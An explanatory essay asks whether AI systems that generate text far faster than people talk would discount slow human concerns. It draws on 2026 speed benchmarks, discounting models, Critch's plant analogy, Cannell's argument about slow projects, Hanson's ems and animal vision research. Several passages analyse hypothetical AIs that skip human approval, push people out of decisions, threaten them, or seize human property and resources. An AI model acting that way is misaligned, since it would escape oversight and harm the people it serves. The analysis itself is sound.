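# Does thinking much faster than people change how an AI weighs slow human concerns?

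## What does it mean for an AI to think faster than a person?

A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often only part of a word. Companies use language models to write software, answer customers and look things up on the web, and most of these models produce text far faster than anyone can talk. People take minutes to answer a message, weeks to settle a dispute and months to recover from an illness. Some writers on fast minds imagine that humans would seem nearly motionless to such an AI, and worry about how this would affect its priorities.

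Whether thinking faster would change how an AI weighs slow human concerns depends on three things that people often confuse: how fast it computes, whether it experiences time, and what it values. A pocket calculator does sums faster than any accountant, but nobody thinks its speed makes it impatient with the accountant.

Wall-clock time is the time an ordinary clock measures, and it is the same for a person and a machine. Subjective time is the amount of thinking or experience a mind gets through. For a machine, which may have no experience, the term covers only thinking. The speed ratio is how many times as much thinking of a given kind one mind does as another in the same wall-clock time. At a ratio of 100, a machine does in one hour the thinking of that kind that would take a person 100 hours. Choosing what to count as a unit of thinking is harder than defining the ratio.

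### The speeds of 2026

The easiest way to measure a model's speed is to count the text it writes. At standard speed, the leading models write about 50 tokens a second. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of measurements from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists OpenAI's September 2026 model at 45 to 49. The firm's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists Anthropic's model from the same month at 62, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.

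Models run much faster on specialized hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. The service uses chips from Cerebras, which makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. The start-up Taalas builds the model into the chip itself, and its HC1 board runs a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at more than 17,000 tokens a second for a single user.

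In *Towards an Integrated Understanding of Speaking Rate in Conversation*, Yuan, Liberman and Cieri (2006) studied 2,438 telephone conversations in English. They divided the total number of words from both speakers by the elapsed time and got 196 words a minute. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that one token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 196 words are about 261 tokens, and human conversation runs at roughly 4.4 tokens a second.

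Suppose an AI agent writes to a patient's daughter to ask which of two appointments would suit her father, and she answers ten minutes later. The table gives each system's speed ratio, how much the system could write in those ten minutes, and how long people would need to say as much in conversation.

| System | Tokens per second | Speed ratio to human talk | Tokens in ten minutes | The same amount as human talk |
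|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frontier model | 50 | 11 | 30,000 | 1.9 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 750 | 170 | 450,000 | 29 hours |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 225 | 590,000 | 38 hours |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 3,900 | 10.2 million | 27 days |

The last two columns hold only for a model that keeps writing while it waits. A language model that has sent its question and has nothing else to do computes nothing until the reply arrives, so its wait contains no subjective time in the sense defined above, however fast the chip is. The 29 hours apply only to an agent that works on something else in the meantime or keeps thinking about the same question.

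An AI's speed also depends partly on what the customer pays for. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) offered one of the company's models at about ten times its usual speed for three times the price. Willison (2026) reports in *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”* that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster. How much faster a model is than a person therefore varies with the service tier.

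### Why no single ratio is right

The speed of human conversation also varies. Conversations in Yuan and colleagues' sample ran from 111 to 291 words a minute, so the ratio for an ordinary frontier model ranges from 20 for the slowest conversation to 8 for the fastest. Excluding silences raised the average from 196 to 236 words a minute. The 196 figure combines both speakers, who each contributed half of it on average, so the ratio to one person's share of a conversation is twice as large.

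Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and put silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that rate, a person would take about half an hour to read 10,000 tokens. According to measurements published in VentureBeat, Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips read that much, reasoned about it and wrote a 500-token answer in 5.6 seconds, about 340 times faster than the person could do the reading alone. The same job took 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service, about 12 times faster than the person's reading.

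Comparing a model's output with a person's speech has a deeper problem. The model's output tokens include reasoning that it writes out for itself and the user never sees, while a person's speech leaves out their unspoken thoughts. The table therefore compares nearly all of the model's written-out thinking with only part of the person's thinking, which overstates the model's speed advantage.

#### Chip clocks

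Comparing hardware gives much larger ratios. Synapses in the brain typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, while the clock in a graphics processor, the usual chip for running AI models, ticks about a billion times a second. By that measure, the machine is ten million to a billion times faster. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay written when Nvidia's H100 was the newest chip of its kind, disputes this comparison because no useful step of a model's work fits into one tick. The basic operation is multiplying two large grids of numbers, which takes at least about 100 microseconds to do efficiently. A typical large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two such multiplications that must be done in sequence. Two hundred multiplications take 20 milliseconds, or 20 million clock ticks, and produce one token, so the model generates 50 tokens a second.

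Engineers have since gone well past the essay's limit. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) explains that ordinary chips spend most of their time fetching the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from separate memory, while Cerebras keeps the weights on the processor. Xiaomi passed 1,000 tokens a second on ordinary graphics processors, partly by having a small model draft a run of tokens that the large model then checks in a single pass. The essay's objection to comparing clocks still holds, because these gains came from spending less time fetching weights and running the large model fewer times, and owed little to faster clocks.

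The essay also compares Kimi K2.6 with the brain by arithmetic operations per second. It assumes the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter, it needs about 6 × 10^10 operations per token, or 6 × 10^13 a second at full speed on Cerebras chips. So although the model produces words 225 times as fast as people talk, it does only around a sixteenth as much arithmetic as one brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough, so the one-sixteenth figure is unreliable, but the ratio clearly depends on the unit chosen.

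#### Tokens and thoughts

Word counts are also an imperfect measure, because words differ in how much information they carry. Even among people, talking faster does little to convey more information. Brown University (2017) reported on a study in which the linguist Uriel Cohen Priva compared fast and slow talkers in two collections of recorded speech and found that the fast talkers used more common words and simpler syntax. A similar pattern holds across languages. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on working memory, gives a speaking rate of around six syllables a second, and fewer in languages where each syllable carries more information, so the information rate stays near 35 to 40 bits a second.

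A model's token speed is a poor guide to how long it takes to finish a task. GPT-6 Astra has five effort levels, which set how much it reasons before it answers. Its token speed is almost the same at all five, but Artificial Analysis measured 3.1 minutes per task at the lowest level, with a score of 43, and 19.2 minutes at the highest, with a score of 57. At the highest level, a user waits 200 seconds for the first word of the answer. OpenAI also compared Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations of computer tasks. Astra scored higher and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol, although its token speed is, if anything, slightly lower than Sol's standard speed.

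The top speed in the table calls for the same caution. The Taalas chip runs a small model from July 2024, which Willison noted the company had compressed aggressively to make it fit. Its figure of 3,900 compares many words from a weak model with a few words from a person. Some fast systems also don't generate one token at a time. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* describes a Google model that fills in blocks of 256 tokens at once, so its token rate overstates the number of steps in which one thought can build on another.

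#### Many copies

A data centre can run thousands of copies of a model side by side, which raises total output but does not make any copy faster. A hundred copies at 50 tokens a second produce 5,000 tokens a second together, but a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before still advances at 50 tokens a second. Chip makers' figures can blur this difference. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026), which covered a new record on a rack of Nvidia chips, had to explain that 848 was the speed of a single session, not the rack's total output.

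Parallel copies can still provide something like depth. Xiaomi suggests running dozens of lines of reasoning at once and keeping the best. But the calculation for the daughter's ten-minute reply differs from the one in the table. If a hundred copies all need her answer, each waits ten minutes, and a hundred times as much work is held up.

#### The pace of everything else

Most tasks involve more than writing. A coding agent also runs tests, loads web pages and waits for other machines, and a faster model doesn't speed up any of that. Er, who writes for Cerebras and so has an incentive to report a large speedup, found that whole tasks on GDPval, a benchmark of office work, went 5.6 times faster in Ultrafast mode than in the standard one, while the model produced tokens up to 14 times faster. If the full factor of 14 applied throughout, a little over 11 percent of the original working time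 went to things that did not speed up, and even an infinitely fast model would finish those tasks only about 8.7 times sooner. A far larger share of laboratory and building work can't be sped up. A commenter on the clock-speed essay gave the example of a robot whose brain might react a million times faster than a person's, but whose limbs could not move, and whose cameras could not gather light, that fast.

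The same calculation applies to whole projects. A software team might need twelve months to rewrite a large program, with nine months spent writing code and three spent running tests, waiting for reviews and deciding what the program should do. If an AI writes the code 170 times faster, the nine months shrink to less than two days, but the other three months remain. The whole project then finishes just under 4 times faster.

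Which ratio to use depends on the question. For an agent that has other work to do while it waits for a person, output speed is a reasonable starting point, because it determines how much the agent can think between human messages. The ratio may be far smaller for the time it takes to finish a whole job, because that time is limited by the part nobody can speed up.

### What delay does to value

Fast thinking could change how an agent treats human concerns by changing how it treats delay. Economists have a standard formula for the effect of delay on value:

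V = A·exp(−r·t)

Here A is what an outcome is worth when it arrives, t is the delay, and V is its value to the agent now. The discount rate r is how fast V falls as the delay grows. At a rate of 5 percent a year, an outcome worth 100 on arrival is worth about 95 now if it is a year away and 61 if it is ten years away. The value halves with each additional 13.9 years of delay. A ten-minute wait reduces it by only about one part in a million.

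The discount rate is per year, which could mean a calendar year or one of the agent's subjective years. If an agent with speed ratio k keeps the 5 percent rate but counts the delay in subjective years, the formula becomes V = A·exp(−r·k·t). With a ratio of 170, value then halves every calendar month instead of every 13.9 years, and a patient's recovery a year from now keeps about 0.02 percent of its value. With a ratio of 3,900, value halves every 31 hours. If the agent converts the rate as well as the delay, 5 percent per calendar year becomes 0.03 percent per subjective year at a ratio of 170, and the product r·t is unchanged. So a high speed ratio makes an agent discount human outcomes more steeply only if the agent applies a fixed rate to its own subjective time. Whether real systems do anything like this is an empirical question.

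An agent may also look impatient because later outcomes are uncertain, even if it has no pure time preference, which means caring less about an outcome only because it comes later. If there is a steady risk h per year that a promised outcome worth A never happens, the chance that it survives a delay of t years is exp(−h·t), and such an agent will value it at A·exp(−h·t). From outside, this looks exactly like pure time preference, but the two should respond differently to speed. The risk that a patient relapses or a company goes bankrupt depends on wall-clock time, so thinking faster doesn't raise it.

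The opportunity cost of waiting is the value of what an agent could have done while it waited, and it grows with the agent's speed. If an agent fixes one software fault every ten minutes at standard speed and must stop work until a person approves its last change, it loses one repair during a ten-minute wait. If the same agent runs at 14 times the token speed, it loses up to 14 repairs, or between five and six if whole tasks speed up only as much as they did in Er's test. The faster agent has a stronger reason to skip the approval, even though it cares about the person's opinion and about next year as much as before. If it can do other work during the wait, it avoids most of the loss.

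### Three routes from speed to priorities

GPT-5.6 Sol is the same model in both of its speed tiers, so it has the same trained preferences at 54 tokens a second as at 750. Speed could therefore affect its priorities only through its circumstances, or if its decisions somehow take its own pace into account. This could plausibly happen in three ways.

One way speed could change how an AI weighs human concerns is by making them less salient, so that the AI less readily notices them, remembers them and brings them into a decision. If an agent writes 450,000 tokens while it waits for a 40-token reply, the reply is less than a ten-thousandth of the record, and it may fall outside the text that the model can take into account at once. This can happen even if the AI has no subjective experience.

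A system that feels nothing can also discount later outcomes. Its discount rate may be a number that programmers wrote into the training procedure, or a tendency that the model picked up from human text. In either case, the effect depends on how strongly the system's choices favour sooner outcomes and which clock measures the delay.

The last way speed could affect an AI's weighing is through the stakes it perceives, meaning how much good or harm it believes depends on an outcome. Part of this effect again requires no experience, since an AI that could finish more work in an hour may correctly judge that more work depends on that hour. There is also a moral claim that an hour counts for more in a faster mind because it contains more felt duration (how long an experience seems to last to the one who has it). Whether felt duration matters morally in this way is disputed in ethics. The claim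 can be true of an AI only if the AI has experiences. But an AI without experiences could still come to accept the claim, perhaps from reading people who believe it, and give its own hours more weight than a patient's.

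## Why would a fast mind care less about slow people?

The fastest system in the previous section writes about 3,900 times as fast as people talk. Writers who worry about fast minds often imagine ratios of a million or more. Nobody can observe such a mind, so they have to reason about what it would care about. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, compares people with plants. Jacob Cannell argued in 2011 that slow projects would require too much thinking from a fast mind. The economist Robin Hanson worked out an economy of fast minds and reached a milder conclusion about the humans in it.

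### People as plants

Critch spent about twelve years trying to convince people that AI could wipe out humanity. His listeners usually asked for one story of how it would happen, thought of a way to prevent that story, and stopped worrying. He began to show them a slow-motion video instead. The camera looks out from a train as it pulls into a station, and the people on the platform hardly move. One reader worked out from the frame rates that the video slows time about 26 times. Critch then asks the viewer to imagine a much larger ratio. His argument runs roughly as follows:

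1. Advanced AI systems will think and act about ten million times faster than people, so in one calendar year they will get through ten million subjective years.
2. To minds that fast, people will look nearly motionless, like plants or rocks.
3. Human civilisation shows little regard for plants, wildlife or insects.
4. A civilisation of fast AIs will therefore probably show little regard for people, and might take them apart for fuel or carbon.

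The arithmetic behind the plant comparison is correct. To a mind ten million times faster than ours, someone walking at 1.34 metres a second would seem to cover 1.2 centimetres a day, which is about how fast a young plant grows. But the ten-million figure comes from comparing transistors with brain cells, and a chip's clock speed is a poor measure of how fast an AI thinks. One of Critch's readers proposed 100 as a plausible ratio and thought the argument still mostly held. At that ratio, the same walker would seem to cover 1.3 centimetres a second and speak two words a minute, which is tedious but far too fast to resemble a plant.

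Critch tried the argument on about 30 people and showed half of them the video. He reported that those who saw it spent more time thinking up their own ways for things to go wrong. This is some evidence that the comparison persuades people, but a misleading comparison can also be persuasive.

Several readers objected that actions don't speed up along with thoughts. One gave the example of a military drone that waits for a human operator to confirm each target. If an AI that thought 100 times faster took over, it would remove that wait, but the drone would still need time to fly. Flying 100 times faster would take 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Another added that an AI trying to gain power would have to deal with people, who would still answer at human speed.

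If asking people is slow, an AI that works around them gains an advantage over one that keeps asking, and so does a company that lets its AI work around them. Competition could then push people out of decisions even if every AI involved cared about them.

On the other hand, a fast mind can give each person more attention. One reader, warning about manipulation, imagined an AI that holds thousands of conversations at once and considers every sentence from several angles before it replies. The same ability would also help a patient. An AI that thinks 170 times as fast as people could do almost three hours of thinking while the patient spends one minute describing her chest pain.

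Another complaint was that the video invites people to picture a sped-up human mind. A person surrounded by people who seemed as still as statues would get bored and stop looking. An AI might not get bored, and it may differ from people in more important ways than speed, such as how it divides the world into things. It also isn't obvious why an AI would want people for their atoms. One reader pointed out that there are better fuels and easier sources of carbon, and that people are the only creatures known to be able to build such an AI.

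### Do people neglect things because they are slow?

Critch's comparison supports his conclusion only if people disregard plants partly because plants are slow. Some psychological evidence suggests that slowness affects how people see other creatures. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) asked 240 people to mark on a 115-millimetre line how much of a mind each of several animals, plants and objects seemed to have. Humans averaged 108, Venus flytraps 32, vines 18, sunflowers 11 and rocks 6. Among the animals, people saw less mind in those that moved much slower or much faster than humans.

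The researchers then showed 63 students films of robots, moving shapes and toy figures, varying how fast they moved. The students attributed the most mind to whatever moved at a human pace. In another experiment, an animated purple blob ate a stop sign, a car and a bicycle at the same speed in every film, while the people in the background moved faster or slower. Viewers thought the blob had the most mind when the people moved at its pace. If an AI judged minds the same way, using its own pace as the standard, it might see little mind in a person.

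These experiments are limited evidence. The slowest films ran at 7 percent of human-like speed, only about 14 times slower, and the differences between the blob films explained just 4 percent of the variation in ratings. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) later concluded in *Timescale Halo* that people may think better of those who move at an average speed in general, not only of their minds. A student experiment that kept walkers within the normal range of human speeds did not find the effect. People also set aside first impressions when they know more about someone, so a nurse doesn't conclude that a patient who moves slowly because of Parkinson's disease has stopped thinking.

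A fast AI that found human conversation too slow to follow could correct its impression of people by playing a recording at higher speed. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that someone who watches a time-lapse film of a plant may similarly feel that the plant wants sunlight. A language model hardly needs to speed anything up, because a message that took someone twenty minutes to write reaches it as finished text.

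Whether people care about a creature seems to depend more on what they think it can feel than on how fast it is. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015) describe research in which people more readily gave moral rights to living beings they thought could feel pleasure and pain. Few people hesitate to swat a housefly, though it is quick, while many would be horrified to see someone hurt a giant tortoise. If a sunflower turned its head a thousand times faster but still felt nothing, it is hard to see why anyone should care about it more.

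People also put great effort into some slow things. Foresters plant oaks that nobody will fell for a century, and governments negotiate over the temperature in 2100. Parents raise a child for eighteen years, although they can't see the child grow from one day to the next. They do it because they love the child, and the slow growth is no reason for them to care less.

However, people do often neglect slow changes. When a forest shrinks by one percent a year, there is no particular day on which anyone must act, and governments have put off cutting emissions for decades. This is partly because people can overlook a gradual change even when they care about where it leads. A fast AI might overlook a patient's gradual decline in the same way. People compensate by keeping records and scheduling inspections, and an AI that valued the patient's health could do that too.

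### A decade in five minutes

Cannell's post also compares watching a human walk to work with watching grass grow, but his main concern is how much subjective time passes for a fast mind while it waits. He assumes brain-like circuits that need about 1,000 clock ticks for one second of human thought. At a billion ticks a second, such a mind runs a million times faster than a person. It gets through a subjective year about every thirty seconds and almost a decade every five minutes.

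That is a bold assumption about hardware. According to the essay about processor clock speeds, an ordinary graphics processor needs about 88 million clock ticks to produce the tokens in one second of human conversation. Cannell's circuits would do the equivalent work in about 1,000.

At a millionfold speed-up, distance matters more as well. Light covers only 300 metres in a subjective second, about the speed of a jetliner. A message that today takes 200 to 300 thousandths of a second to cross the world would take between two and three and a half subjective days. Cannell points out that when messages between human groups took months, languages and cultures drifted apart, and he expects fast minds to split into local civilisations for the same reason. What he infers about slow projects comes to this:

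1. The faster a mind runs, the more thinking it could do in each year that a project takes.
2. The payoff from a slow or distant project does not grow to match.
3. As minds speed up, they will therefore find fewer slow or distant projects worth starting.

Cannell was writing about space travel. He thought that humanity could already send an expedition to a nearby star, but that the same resources would earn more if people spent them on better computers, and that the gap would widen as minds got faster. He did not apply the argument to human welfare, but someone easily could. If a stroke patient takes a year to learn to speak again, a million subjective years would pass for a mind that thinks a million times faster than people do.

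His readers raised several objections. One doubted that a machine which does a century's thinking in a day must care as little about tomorrow as people care about the next century. On this reader's view, a natural discount rate depends on how long the machine expects to last and how far ahead it can predict better than chance. If it expects to run for ten calendar years, a one-year project takes a tenth of its remaining life whether it thinks at human speed or a million times faster, because the speed-up lengthens the project and the life equally. Another reader said less formally that a mind that thinks a million times faster might be very impatient, but it would also live a million times longer.

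The point about prediction supports Cannell's view a little. A fast mind can probably forecast a patient's recovery at least as far ahead in calendar time as a person can, because the body still heals at its usual pace. Other fast minds are harder to forecast, since they can change their plans thousands of times in a morning. A reader gave the example of electronic markets, where machines trade so quickly that prices may change before a useful message can arrive from a machine more than a few kilometres away. If there were many fast minds, anything that depends on their decisions might become unpredictable within days, which could hurt long projects.

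The simplest objection was that an agent can wait. One reader said that an agent bored of watching a bullet cross a room could sleep for a few milliseconds. Today's language models in effect do this already whenever they wait for a reply. A fast mind can also start a slow project and turn to something else. Engineers don't have to think about a rocket for its whole journey, and patients do most of their recovering without a doctor in the room. The burden of a project is the attention and equipment it uses, which may be small even when the project takes a year.

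Waiting might be harder for a mind copied from a human brain. In a related discussion, someone objected that at a millionfold speed-up, a second would feel like more than eleven days, and turning a page would take more than a week. A human-like mind might find this as bad as solitary confinement. The reply was that the mind could slow to a human pace whenever it wanted to talk with humans.

Other readers thought that Cannell had projected human impatience onto machines. If an AI's goal is for sick people to recover, how long the wait feels is irrelevant unless the goal includes not waiting. Several added that a few patient agents would be enough to colonise space even if all the others stayed at home. This weakens Cannell's forecast about space colonisation, but it gives people little reason to feel safe, because an AI can pursue almost any goal patiently.

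#### Whose discount rate?

In a separate forum debate, one participant wanted to build machines with a steep discount rate, arguing that an agent that wants its rewards soon is easier to control through trade and won't spend decades accumulating power. An opponent answered that trade is a weak form of control, because the machine would soon own everything and people would have nothing left to offer.

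The first participant set a different standard for human welfare, which a machine should discount at the same rate as people do. If the machine discounted people's future more steeply, it could threaten to ruin that future and would lose little, by its own standards, if it had to carry out the threat. If it discounted human happiness much less steeply, it could threaten to delay that happiness, since the delay would matter more to people than to the machine. The opponent thought the machine didn't need its own discount rate, because a machine that wants for people what they want for themselves will also adopt their preferences about timing.

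On either view, the discount rate comes from people, who measure delay in calendar years. A machine that applied that rate to its own subjective years would badly misjudge their preferences. Whether a system trained by reinforcement learning could make this mistake depends on the time steps it uses for discounting.

### An economy at a thousand times human speed

The fast minds in Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) are copies of people. He supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it as a computer model, which he calls an em. An em responds as the original person would, so it could really be bored or impatient. Ems are hypothetical, but they are a useful case because the objection that an AI may lack human feelings doesn't apply to them.

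Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed and that the em economy would double about every month, compared with every 15 years for today's economy. He explained the figure of 1,000 in a podcast interview, Future Thinkers' *Robin Hanson*. Skills go out of date in roughly the time the economy takes to double, and an em's mind can stay productive for perhaps a subjective century. To fit a career into a month, the em has to run around 1,000 times faster than a human, which turns one month into 83 subjective years. Running much faster would make distance a problem, because ems gain by working close together in big cities, and at 1,000 times human speed they start to notice the delay in talking to anyone more than about 40 kilometres away.

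Speed also costs money. Hanson estimates on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that thinking twice as fast would cost about twice as much over a wide range of speeds, so ems would choose speeds to suit their work. Ems that often talk to humans would run at close to human speed. For example, an em that counselled grieving widows would have no reason to pay to think 1,000 times faster than they do.

Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that all humans would quickly have to retire because ems could do almost every job better. Humans as a group would still be rich and get richer fast, but he advises individuals to make sure they have assets or insurance of their own. The ems would crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. The whole era might last only a year or two, and Hanson does not know what would follow it.

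His case that ems would let humans keep their property goes roughly like this:

1. Ems are so fast and cheap that humans can no longer earn wages.
2. Humans start out owning much of the em economy and can live on the returns.
3. Ems may rely on the same legal, financial and political systems that protect human property, and may keep many social ties with humans.
4. There is therefore a reasonable hope that humans will live on as the retirees of this world.

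Ems have another reason to protect retirees. After about a subjective century of work, each em must retire to a slower speed, and then it too depends on faster minds to respect its savings.

Growth this fast would make delay expensive even for perfectly patient people. If investments kept pace with the economy, a sum invested for a year would grow about 4,000-fold. A treatment that took a year to pay off would have to return more than 4,000 times its cost to beat an ordinary investment. This is the most defensible version of Cannell's point about opportunity cost. However, human shareholders would benefit from the same growth and could spend the proceeds on slow things that no em wanted.

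#### Would the rules hold?

The economist Bryan Caplan thought that Hanson's numbers undermined this hope. In an Econlib exchange (2016), he supposed that each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property. Because ems live millennia in a human year, he put the chance at around 40 percent a year. Hanson replied that Caplan had read too much reassurance into the book, and that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry".

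Caplan's figure requires about 100 generations in a calendar year. At 1,000 times human speed, that means a new generation every ten subjective years. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years, a calendar year contains 40 generations, and the risk falls to about 18 percent over one calendar year and 33 percent over two. That is still alarming, given that he started from half a percent.

The calculation also assumes that each generation decides afresh. Ems who inherit working courts and contracts might be less likely than their ancestors to abandon them. Caplan, however, predicts in a shorter assessment, also on Econlib (2016), that ems would develop a separate identity and social network within a few generations, making violent conflict more likely. He sees this danger only if ems have human-like psychology. If they are psychologically like robots, he expects humans to stay in charge.

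Hanson trusts law more than shared values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and mostly needs neighbours who are law-abiding enough to respect her property. She needn't care much about their values if they get what they want by trade.

Some readers found this too modest. The post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues that an AI that wanted people to have what they want would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, by a writer who had doubted Hanson and came to partly agree with him, argues that, at first sight, strong AIs would steal a person's property whenever the extra value their replacement for that person could get from it covered the cost of the theft. Speed makes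 theft more tempting, since a faster user can do more with the same land or machines in a year, but it also means the AIs could afford to offer the owner a very good price. Whether they buy or steal depends on how much they care about the owner and on what the law would do to them.

Some historical evidence supports Hanson. *Life after work*, by Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation, notes that public social spending in developed countries rose from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent in the twenty-first. As societies grew richer, they gave more to people who don't work. But those people vote, and most workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. An em or an AI would have those reasons to support humans only if someone arranged for it to.

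### Which premises are about speed?

Critch and Cannell each combine a claim about speed with a claim about values. Critch starts from the premise that people would look almost motionless to a fast AI, but his argument also needs the AI to share people's indifference to plants and extend it to people. Cannell argues that a faster mind can do more thinking in a year, and that it would rather have this extra thinking than whatever the slow project achieves.

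At Hanson's speed ratio of 1,000, an era of a year or two could contain a thousand years or more of em history, so the rules protecting humans would face many tests in a short time. Whether ems keep those rules depends on what they value, including their ties to humans and the stability of their own savings. In all three cases, even if the premise about speed is true, a fast mind could still look after people if it valued them enough to wait.

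## Do animals that see faster live in slower time?

Critch, Cannell and Hanson had to imagine their fast minds, but biologists can study real animals whose eyes are faster than ours, which they sometimes describe as living in slow motion. Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals “see the world" more quickly than others* (2026), a statement about a study of 237 species, describes some insects and birds as "effectively experiencing a slower-moving world". If that is right, animals might offer evidence about whether a fast mind loses interest in slow things.

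Biologists usually measure the speed of vision by flicker fusion frequency, the number of flashes per second (hertz, or Hz) at which a flickering light starts to look steady. Some lamps on the European electricity supply flicker at 100 Hz (Lafitte, Sordello and colleagues, 2022, *A flashing light may not be that flashy*). People see a steady light because their limit is about 60 or 65 Hz. The pied flycatcher, a small insect-eating songbird, has a limit of 146 Hz and could probably see the lamp flash.

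### How biologists time an eye

Some researchers train animals. *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy, McNally and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which chickens got food for choosing correctly between a flickering window and a steady one. The experimenters varied the flicker rate and brightness until the birds could no longer tell the windows apart. Other researchers watch for a reflex that makes an animal's eyes or head follow moving stripes.

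An electroretinogram uses electrodes to record the retina's electrical response to a flashing light, so the animal needs no training. Donner (2021) explains in *Temporal vision* that the limit is the flash rate at which this response no longer stands out from background noise. This shows what the eye could pass on to the brain, which may be more than the animal notices. Donner reports that when a light flickers between colours too fast for people to see the changes, neurons still respond to them as far along as the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. For ordinary flicker, however, neither Healy and colleagues nor Lafitte and colleagues found a significant difference between behavioural and electrical measurements.

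Brightness affects the measured limit more than the method does. In one set of human results that Donner analysed, the limit rose by about 17 Hz with every tenfold increase in brightness. Biologists therefore look for the highest value an animal reaches in any light, but many experiments test too few brightness levels to find it. Lafitte and colleagues judged only 14 percent of the 200 values they collected to have a low risk of bias, and these values were higher than those from weaker studies.

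The table compares ten kinds of animal. The values for the starfish, human, dog, flycatcher and insects come from *Research reveals which animals perceive time the fastest* (2022), which reports preliminary results that Kevin Healy presented that year. The other values come from the 2013 paper.

| Animal | Flicker fusion frequency (Hz) | Compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Crown-of-thorns starfish | 0.7 | 0.01 |
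| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 0.2 |
| Tokay gecko | 20 | 0.3 |
| Cat | 55 | 0.8 |
| Human | 65 | 1 |
| Dog | 75 | 1.2 |
| Chicken | 87 | 1.3 |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 | 1.8 |
| Pied flycatcher | 146 | 2.2 |
| Blowfly, dragonfly | 300 | 4.6 |

The published range depends on which animals a review includes. Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, a report by Jason Schukraft, gives about 7 to 200 Hz for some 70 species. Lafitte and colleagues covered 156 species and found values from 0.57 Hz for a snail to 300–500 Hz for a beetle. The beetle's figure is doubtful because it comes from a heat-sensing organ rather than an eye, and the scientists who measured it acknowledged that it was inaccurate.

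### Which animals have fast eyes?

Healy and colleagues collected values for 34 vertebrate species, from tiger salamanders to yellowfin tuna. They also recorded each species' body mass, the light it usually lives in, and its resting metabolic rate (how much energy each gram of its body uses at rest). The equation that fitted best was:

F = 118.6 + 13.2·log₁₀(q) − 0.0002·M − 41.1·D

Here F is the flicker fusion frequency in hertz, q is the metabolic rate in watts per gram, and M is the body mass in grams. D is 1 for species that live in dim light and 0 for the rest. A metabolic rate ten times higher is associated with a flicker fusion frequency about 13 Hz higher. The frequency tends to be 2 Hz lower with an extra 10 kilograms of body mass, and 41 Hz lower in species that live in dim light. For a 67-kilogram human, the equation gives about 67 Hz, compared with 60 Hz in the data.

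The equation accounts for 79 percent of the variation among the species, but it can be far off for any one of them. In *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (2016), Boström, Dimitrova and colleagues used a model based on the equation to predict 95 Hz for the pied flycatcher, which is 51 Hz too low.

Healy and colleagues argue that fast vision is worth the energy it uses only if the body can respond in time. A heavy animal can't change direction quickly, so it gains little from seeing exactly how its prey swerves. Dim light also slows vision, because the eye needs longer to gather enough light to see.

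Later work supports an effect of how an animal lives better than an effect of its size. Lafitte and colleagues found no significant effect of body size. Haarlem (2025) compared 229 species in *Quantifying variation in the temporal resolution of the visual system* and found no effect of body length, but large differences between animals that move and feed in different ways. Flying species averaged 129 Hz, land species 61 and aquatic species 40. The flying species had faster eyes than the land species in both bright and dim habitats, so daylight alone doesn't explain the difference. In the seven best-studied classes of animals, movement, feeding and light together accounted for 57 percent of the variation.

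Haarlem, Healy and their colleagues published the study of 237 species in 2026. According to Trinity College Dublin, flying species again had limits about twice as high as the others, and predators that chase fast prey had faster vision than animals whose food moves slowly or not at all. Haarlem's thesis had not found this second difference. Its active hunters averaged 67 Hz, and its grazers, which move around to find food that doesn't flee, averaged 77 Hz. The active hunters included animals that make only a short dash at their prey, which may have hidden an effect of long chases. In University of Galway's *Fast-paced lives demand faster vision*, Healy said that the escolar, a deep-sea fish, can see fewer than ten frames a second, and deep-sea isopods, which are crustaceans, only a couple.

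### How much people differ

*The speed of sight* (Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues, 2024) tested 88 adults aged 18 to 35. Each person looked through a tube at a small white light in a black box and turned a dial to make it flash faster until it seemed steady. They then turned the dial down from a very fast rate until they saw flashes. Finally, the researchers showed each person 50 flickering lights at rates near that person's limit, in random order, and calculated the highest rate at which the person saw flicker 80 percent of the time. These rates ranged from 34 to 61 Hz and averaged about 50 Hz.

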